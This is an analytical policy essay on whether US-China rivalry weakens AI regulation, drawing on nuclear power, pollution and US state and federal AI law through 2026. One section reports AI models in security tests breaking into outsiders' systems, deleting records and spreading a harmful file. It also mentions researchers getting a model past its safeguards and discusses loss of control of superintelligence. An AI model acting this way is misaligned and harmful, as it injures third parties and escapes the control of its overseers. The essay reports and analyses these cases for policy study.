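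This dispute matters to whether states will race because rivals are estimated to catch up within months. If that estimate is right, a country that keeps a dangerous model off the market gives up sales for a brief gain in safety, unless its rival holds back too. That is much closer to the trust dilemma than to the case where each state keeps strict rules whatever the other does. The incentive to allow sales is not decisive, since in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a few weeks without any matching step from Beijing. But when the risk is misuse, a government's restraint needs some explanation other than the harm being confined to its own country.

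### Was there a race for nuclear power?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power, pointing out that countries raced to build bombs but not power stations. Accidents at power stations hurt people nearby, and most observers think the resulting backlash badly stunted the industry. The comparison is good, but the history supports their case less than they suggest.

American officials in the 1950s believed they were in a race to develop nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the government saw little immediate need for nuclear electricity but dreaded falling behind Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that energy-hungry countries would drift towards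 the Soviet Union if it won. Congress opened the technology to private companies the following year, mostly to preserve American leadership and prestige.

The same law required the Commission both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. Walker and Wellock judge that the two duties proved incompatible, and that promotion usually came first. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would stop the industry before it got started. The Commission let companies start building a reactor before they had settled every safety question, provided there was "reasonable assurance" that it would be safe. It also approved an experimental type of reactor on the shore of Lake Erie in Michigan despite the reservations of its own panel of safety experts.

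A government that saw a civilian technology as a contest with a rival power was lax about safety at home. Narayanan and Kapoor call this exception theoretically possible, but it has a precedent in nuclear power, the industry they chose as their reassuring example.

The competition over nuclear power was still some way from a race to the bottom. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would build more and better reactors, not that it would undercut American safety rules. They also knew that an accident could set the industry back by years. Not everyone agreed that there was a race. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, insisted that "we are not engaged in a kilowatt race", according to a June 1956 newspaper report, *Development of Atom Power*. That year Congress narrowly rejected a bill to build six pilot plants, though the bill's supporters said that the country was falling behind. Electricity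 companies, which would have had to pay for failures, mostly held back.

### Chernobyl and the backlash

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 gives a rough value for s. About 70 percent of the fallout landed in Belarus, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), and significant amounts landed in Ukraine and Russia. All three were part of the Soviet Union, so if fallout is a fair measure of harm, s was above 0.7. The rest spread as far as Norway, the Alps and the mountains of Wales and Scotland.

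If Belarus had already been independent, s would have been far lower for the same explosion. Belarus was still spending 22 percent of its national budget on the consequences in 1991, the year it left the Soviet Union. How much harm counts as local depends on where the borders are, and a large country bears a larger share of the harm from its own accidents than a small one does.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and Swedish instruments detected the radiation before Moscow told other countries. Governments responded later that year with two international conventions, whose members promised to notify other countries of any accident that might affect them and to help in an emergency. The conventions addressed harm that crosses borders but left each government to decide how safe its own reactors had to be. This is roughly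 what we would expect if governments thought most of the danger was domestic.

The backlash against nuclear power was real, but in the United States it followed a distant accident more than a local one. The number of American reactors kept climbing steeply after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and stopped growing only after Chernobyl, thousands of miles away. Makarin and colleagues found the sharpest slowdown in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. After allowing for national wealth or long-run trends, they estimate that yearly growth in operating reactors fell by 1.0 to 1.2 per country in democracies and by about 0.3 elsewhere.

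Reactors take many years to build, so some of that slowdown must have come from decisions made before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. A drop in plant openings in 1988, for example, may well be due to a drop in orders in 1978. The estimates therefore probably overstate the accident's own effect.

Financial interests, as well as fear, worked against nuclear power after Chernobyl. In the United States, members of Congress who received donations from fossil fuel companies were more likely than others to vote against nuclear power after the accident, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it, although they were no more likely than others to raise other public safety issues. These are correlations, but they suggest that an accident changes policy more easily when an organised group gains from stricter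 rules. People who want stricter rules on AI may need allies who would gain from them.

Harm at home gave governments a reason to restrain nuclear power, but the restraint did not always make people safer. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear power led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air, though they warn against taking the figure literally. Old reactors, which have more accidents, also stayed open past their planned retirement.

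### Selling reactors abroad

Competition between states was most open in the export market. In the early years of the industry, TIME's *ATOMIC ENERGY* reported that the United States had moved ahead of the Soviet Union and Britain in a "race" for the world market by offering loans to foreign buyers of American reactors. Buyers had to promise to cooperate with Washington in developing nuclear energy. TIME also reported that Murray wanted the first reactor to go to Japan because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

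States kept competing in nuclear power after Chernobyl. Russia is building 20 reactors around the world, PBS reported in 2026, and leads the export market. China has 61 reactors in operation and nearly 40 under construction, and it aims to overtake the United States in nuclear capacity. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, now calls Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". Belarus, which received most of Chernobyl's fallout in 1986, agreed in 2011 to buy its first nuclear plant from Russia with about $10 billion in Russian credit.

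The contest to export nuclear reactors shows that states can compete hard for a civilian technology even when accidents are local, and that local harm does not restrain them forever. It does not prove that exporters cut safety to win orders. They seem to have relied mainly on loans and political ties, and a buyer that would have to live beside the reactor could refuse an unsafe one. A similar contest over AI exports would be worrying mainly where the buyer is too poor or too dependent on the seller to do its own testing.

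### What pollution shows

Countries could also race to the bottom in environmental policy, by letting factories pollute in order to attract them. David Wheeler, an economist at the World Bank, tested this idea in *Racing to the Bottom?* (2001) by looking at China, Brazil and Mexico, which were receiving most of the foreign investment that went to developing countries. If they had been competing through lax rules, the air in their industrial cities should have got dirtier, but it got cleaner. The people who breathe the smoke live near the factories, and they tend to demand controls as they grow richer.

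Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other places, partly because manufacturers wanted to sell in such a large market. He called this the "California effect". A large country with strict AI rules might similarly influence foreign companies that want to sell there.

The evidence from rivers is less encouraging. In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2002), the economist Hilary Sigman compared monitoring stations around the world and found more pollution just upstream of international borders than at similar places elsewhere. Much of the damage from that pollution falls on the country downstream.

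The evidence on air and river pollution fits the local-harm argument well, since governments are more careful with pollution that harms their own people. It is a weaker guide to how governments act when they have more to gain. Controlling pollution is a small part of most factories' costs, so a country gains little from lax rules. A government that expects AI to determine which country leads the world could accept far more harm at home than one trying to attract a factory.

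### When competition causes the accident

An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the system had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that braking too often would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit.

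Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this case to argue that sorting harm into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, which comes from the incentives around a technology. The accident and misuse labels both refer to the last step before the harm, such as a faulty system or a malicious user. If everyone is under pressure to take risks, replacing one careless engineer changes little. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

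Structural harm can also occur when nothing malfunctions and nobody has bad intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the railways of 1914. Tightly linked timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians still dispute this. Possible equivalents for AI include monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. Most of these harms would be domestic but, like the harms of social media, they are hard to trace to a particular product.

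The Uber case also involved competition between state governments. In late 2016 California stopped Uber's test cars because the company had not obtained the required permits. Arizona's governor publicly welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy. The risk of accidents on its own roads did not deter Arizona from using light rules to win business from a neighbour. The governor suspended Uber's tests only after the death in 2018, and did so within days.

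Waiting for an accident to reveal a problem may be tolerable with crashes, where one death led to a correction, but it would be terrible with a rarer and larger accident. National governments also have no higher authority that can set a common rule, as the federal government can for Arizona and California. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress this gap, but their main example of governments under competitive pressure is autonomous weapons. For civilian AI, their case is much stronger for companies than for national governments.

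### Models that broke into strangers' systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computers during security tests. These cases count as accidents because the companies did not intend the harm, but the victims were not the companies' customers or staff.

Anthropic reported in September that its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four incidents. In one, a model downloaded user data and deleted records at a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. In another, a model put a harmful file on a public software website, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company unconnected with the test, and the model used it to get further into that company's systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed anything, according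 to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The same account names Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the victim of a similar incident at OpenAI.

Google's model Gemini broke into three companies, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Meta has also disclosed a case. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* connects the incidents at all four companies to tests by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. Google said that Gemini stopped before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its testing of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic acknowledges the incident in *Improving our alignment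 and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic has not said which countries its victims were in, so its incidents do not prove that the harm crossed a border, but nothing about them would have confined the harm to one country. An American company had a test built by an Israeli firm, and computers in any country could download a file from a public website. For a system that acts over the internet, s may be as low for accidents as it is for cybercrime.

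The damage was small, and the models were running without their usual safeguards on tasks that involved breaking into something. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary use will hurt strangers. They are better evidence that accidents can cause harm beyond the place where the AI is used. A faulty AI agent with internet access can hurt someone who has never heard of it, whereas a faulty X-ray reader hurts the patient whose X-ray it reads.

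### Loss of control would not stay local

The most serious objection concerns AI that nobody can stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing towards superintelligence might lose the race, stumble into a war, or lose control of what it builds and so endanger all of humanity.

They expect racing to make this more likely. Racing leaves safety research with less time, money and staff, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. No regulator has authority over states, so the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

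A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill everyone at home too, so even a purely selfish government has a strong reason to avoid causing one. But the local-harm argument fails here because, as in the trust dilemma, a government's own caution is not enough to protect its people. If China lost control of a superintelligence, American rules would not protect Americans.

Governments also have to believe in the danger before it can restrain them. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. People learned from Chernobyl what a reactor accident looked like, but losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it.

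Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Rendall and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though that forecast doesn't cover whether such AI would succeed in gaining power.

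Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that pursues its task recklessly to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. The 2026 incidents are some evidence against this, because Anthropic concedes that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic did find the problem afterwards, and when it recreated the situation, its newer models took harmful actions less often. So the correction process Narayanan and Kapoor rely on does exist, but in this case it began after outsiders had been hurt.

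Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will persuade China to join one. So far, they see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they take the repeated loosening of US limits on chip exports as evidence that the United States is not consistently racing either.

### Which harms the argument covers

The argument depends on whether a country's own rules can protect its own people. How a harm reaches its victims affects this more than whether anyone intended it.

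| Harm | Who gets hurt | Do strict rules at home protect people at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software or a self-driving car fails where people use it | Mostly people in that country | Yes, whatever the rival does |
| An exported product fails | People in the buyer's country | The buyer's rules do, but the seller's government has less reason to act |
| Criminals use a model to attack computers | People anywhere | Better defences do; limits on models do so only briefly unless rivals adopt them too |
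| An AI agent goes astray on the internet | People anywhere | Partly, since a foreign agent can do the same damage |
| A developer loses control of a superintelligence | Everyone | No, unless every country able to build one is careful |

The local-harm argument is strong for the harms in the top row, which include most of what hospital regulators and transport authorities deal with, though a government that wants the prize badly enough may still accept them. It gives little reassurance about the harms in the bottom three rows. A single frontier model can cause harm in every row, because it may read scans, write code for a thief and run as an agent on the open internet. A government could therefore follow its own interests by being strict about how its hospitals use a model but careless about the model's release. If the United States and China start a race to the bottom in civilian AI, it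 is more likely to show in their rules for frontier models and exports than in their rules for hospitals and roads.

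## What the United States has done about AI rules

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that regulation had not clearly slowed, they judged the United States mainly by how active its state legislatures were. The Trump administration has since tried repeatedly to restrain those legislatures, often in the name of beating China. But in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models, which suggests that speed is not its only concern.

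State governments lead on AI regulation while the federal government plays a smaller role, as Wu (2025) points out in *Techno-Federalism*. States also have less to gain from a race with China. If a hospital's software fails in Denver, Colorado bears the harm, but the whole country shares any gain from staying ahead of China. In the terms of the worked example, g is small for a state while s is still fairly large. A state may regulate loosely to win business from its neighbours, as Arizona did with Uber, but it has little reason to do so to compete with China. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, moves the decision to the federal government, which cares most about staying ahead of China.

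### Counting bills and laws

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cited 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which had passed. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counted slightly fewer bills for 2024 and almost twice as many for 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the number of laws for 2026 that New York University's Center on Technology Policy had counted by 1 July. The figure for bills in 2026 comes from the *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) on Intelligibberish, a little-known website, so it deserves less trust.

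| Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | MultiState |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState |
| 2025, to 1 July | – | 121 | Brennen |
| 2026, to 1 July | – | 109 | Brennen |
| 2026, to the end of March | 1,561 | – | Intelligibberish |

By Brennen's count, the states passed 159 AI laws in 2025, about three quarters of them in the first half of the year. If 2026 follows the same pattern, they will pass about 143, a tenth fewer, even though legislators seem to be introducing more bills than ever.

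The number of states passing AI laws fell further, from 39 in the first half of 2025 to 29 in the first half of 2026. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for four of the ten states in that drop. Ten of the states without a new AI law were also still in session in July.

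Trackers report different totals because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes bills on self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and spending on AI education. It also includes bills that loosen the rules, such as those that create "sandboxes" where companies can test products under lighter regulation. The National Conference of State Legislatures looked only at bills aimed at the private sector and found 589 in 2025, about half of MultiState's total, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech industry group, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws that year, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many states also carry unfinished bills over to the next year, so adding annual totals can count the same bill twice.

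### How strict the laws are

A count of bills says very little about what companies have to do. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by whom they bind:

- 27 contained no requirements at all. One set up a task force to study AI, for example.
- 22 applied only to public bodies. California's police, for instance, must disclose when they have used AI to write a report.
- 67 banned or punished particular uses of AI, above all deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.
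- 28 put duties on private companies that build or use AI, and most of those covered a single profession or type of use.

Only about 2% of the bills introduced in 2025 therefore became laws that bind AI companies or the businesses using their products. If the mix was similar in 2024, about 19 of that year's 99 laws were binding in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor's count of 700 bills is good evidence that legislators were interested in AI, but not that they were regulating it strictly. The count also leaves out the older rules for high-risk industries that Narayanan and Kapoor stressed.

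But one law in a big state can matter more than dozens of laws about deepfakes. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024) called the bill the most ambitious AI regulation yet proposed in the country. A year later California enacted SB 53, and New York passed a similar law. Developers of frontier models must now adopt safety plans, assess the most serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The California law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their plans, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*.

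Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by also requiring outside audits from 2028. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed this one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The company called the trend a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows, as in Vogel's California effect. State rules for frontier models thus grew stricter during the same two years in which talk of a race was most prominent in Washington.

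Brennen reports the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad laws against discrimination by AI. Colorado had passed the first in 2024, aimed at systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

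Texas considered a bill much like Colorado's first law. Legislators introduced it in December 2024, and a month later Trump issued an order making AI deregulation a priority, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*. Texas eventually passed a version without many of the original bill's duties on private companies.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

Trump repealed President Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the race for "global dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the plan called for removing "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead".

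House Republicans had already gone further in May 2025, when the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads on AI in the House, later called it a "messaging amendment" and said he had been "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, as MeriTalk reported in *Obernolte*. By his account, it was meant to start a debate about which level of government should regulate what, a much milder aim than winning a race. But he had reason to play down a proposal that had lost so badly. Supporters tried to add the moratorium to the annual defence bill that December and failed again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption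 Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband subsidies from states with "onerous" AI laws. He presented a single national framework as a way "to keep pace with China", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Unlike most talk of a race, this argument ties the rivalry with China to a specific decision about rules. Governors of both parties objected, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, who replied that "an executive order can't block states".

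The administration's chip policy casts doubt on the stated reason. In the same month, it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Those chips would surely help Chinese developers more than Colorado's discrimination law held back American ones. A government that put beating China first would have been more likely to block the chip sales and tolerate the law.

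In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace the states' rules. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the request "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. None of these measures, including the executive order, is an act of Congress.

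### What the pressure achieved

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, a safety law for frontier models. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Those running popular chatbots that children might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

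A committee of Utah's House approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The letter's best-known sentence does not mention China, so the case is stronger evidence that the administration could stop a state safety rule than that it did so because of a foreign rival. The effect may not last, because Fiefia has since unseated a state senator with nearly 70 percent of the primary vote and plans to bring the bill back, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

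It is less clear why Colorado weakened its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the original version, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. But Governor Polis had doubts from the start. When he signed the law in 2024, he told legislators he was worried that it would hamper innovation in Colorado. His concern was the state's own economy, and he raised it months before Trump returned to office. The lawsuits may have prompted the rewrite, but Colorado might well have weakened the law without them.

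Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it, arguing that it would make state rules more fragmented. The state also gave legal protection to whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, but left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits that other states require.

Brennen looked for signs across the country that the threat to broadband money had deterred states from passing AI laws. If it had, the states with the most to lose should have passed fewer. The result depended on California, which had yet to pass its AI laws for the year. With California counted among the states without AI laws, those that had passed laws by July stood to receive an average of $742 million from the programme, against $921 million for those that had not. Once California passes its laws, the averages become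 $874 million and $780 million, which reverses the pattern. Party control also made little difference. AI laws had passed in 61 percent of states where Republicans held both the governorship and the legislature, compared with 69 percent of states where Democrats held both.

The topics of the laws changed more than their number. Trump's December order exempted state laws on child safety and on data centres, and states passed many of both kinds. In 2025 only California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. By July 2026 another 14 states had done so, eight of them under Republican control. States also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which tightened the rules on how companies build and run the centres.

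Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators towards these safer topics, but that both would have attracted a lot of attention without it. He is probably right, since parents would worry about chatbots with or without the order. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) summed up the half-year by reporting that states were "increasingly doing" what Trump had warned them not to do.

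### The government switches off two models

Federal policy on the most capable models changed in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and told agencies to prepare for government testing of new models, though he introduced the order by saying that America leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

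Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days, and that companies had argued the longer period would slow their releases. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

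Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what companies may send abroad, to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

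The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. Officials feared that others could use the same method for cyberattacks. Anthropic responded that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

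The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

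On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. By early August, the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework, but it refused to publish it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Adam Conner wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that is hostile to Trump. His article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), uses the same label and points out that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers. The label seems fair to me only in a limited sense, because a company can still legally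 release a model without asking permission, though after June doing so would be a large commercial risk.

The resulting system is stricter than anything Biden imposed, since his 2023 order contained only two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small by comparison.

Trump's June order is also much less predictable than an ordinary law. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rule-making and accountability. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of harm, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days.

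The legal basis for the withdrawal was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model. A Biden-era rule would have given Commerce a firmer basis for controlling the models, but the Trump administration had repealed it in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation".

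### Why rivalry led to more control

The withdrawal was a competitive setback. In mid-June, while Anthropic's two models were unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download. A month later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned Trump in June that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could turn off their products overnight. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the new limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

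Fear of China slowed Washington's approval of the models, whereas in a race to the bottom it should have sped approval up. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* links the tighter oversight to concern that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Holding back a model that a rival might use against you protects your own people and denies the rival an advantage. A government may therefore restrain its companies for both safety and competitive reasons, even when the other side does nothing.

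This kind of restraint covers only some dangers. The classified test measures hacking ability, and Anthropic's promises in return for its models concerned security and malicious use. Neither would help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool. Because the measures target the rival's use of American models, they could coexist with very loose rules on Americans' own use of those models.

Fear of China may not have been the main motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over the use of the company's AI in warfare, and Anthropic was suing. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate but worries about an administration with a record of punishing its opponents. But the request to OpenAI suggests that a grudge against Anthropic was not the only motive.

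### The FRONTIER Act after the elections

Congress has yet to pass a law that would replace the states' rules or give the new federal controls a basis in statute. The leading attempt began on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use those models.

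In exchange for preemption, the draft proposed substantial regulation. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. The plans had to address catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft was in some respects stricter than California's law, which does not require regular outside audits. Preemption can therefore raise or lower standards, depending on what replaces the state laws.

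Business groups welcomed the draft, while consumer and labour groups attacked its freeze on state laws. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

Obernolte and Trahan then split the package. Eleven of the less contentious bills cleared the House Science Committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Section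 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers regarding risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The November 2026 elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

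Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have released an outline of another proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, published a draft in March that would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also make providers of high-risk AI pay for audits of political bias.

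Industry still wants one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Schruers argued that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most. In the same debate, Fiefia said he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a three-year freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

The new Democratic majority will find it easier to block a broad ban on state AI laws than to pass strict rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. They will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The states may act sooner, because Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments.

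### How much regulation there would have been anyway

To show that competition with China weakened American regulation, we would need to know what the United States would have done without that competition. Nobody can observe that, but there are some clues.

American AI regulation was light to begin with. By November 2024 Congress had passed no major AI law since 2020, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and Biden's executive order imposed little beyond a modest reporting requirement on companies training the largest models. Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States generally prefers to regulate only after harm has appeared. The race argument did not create that preference, though it may have strengthened it.

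The campaign against state laws also had plenty of support for reasons unrelated to China. Companies dislike dealing with 50 sets of rules. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but the argument would be the same if China had no AI industry. A Republican administration that wanted less regulation in general would probably have opposed Colorado's law anyway.

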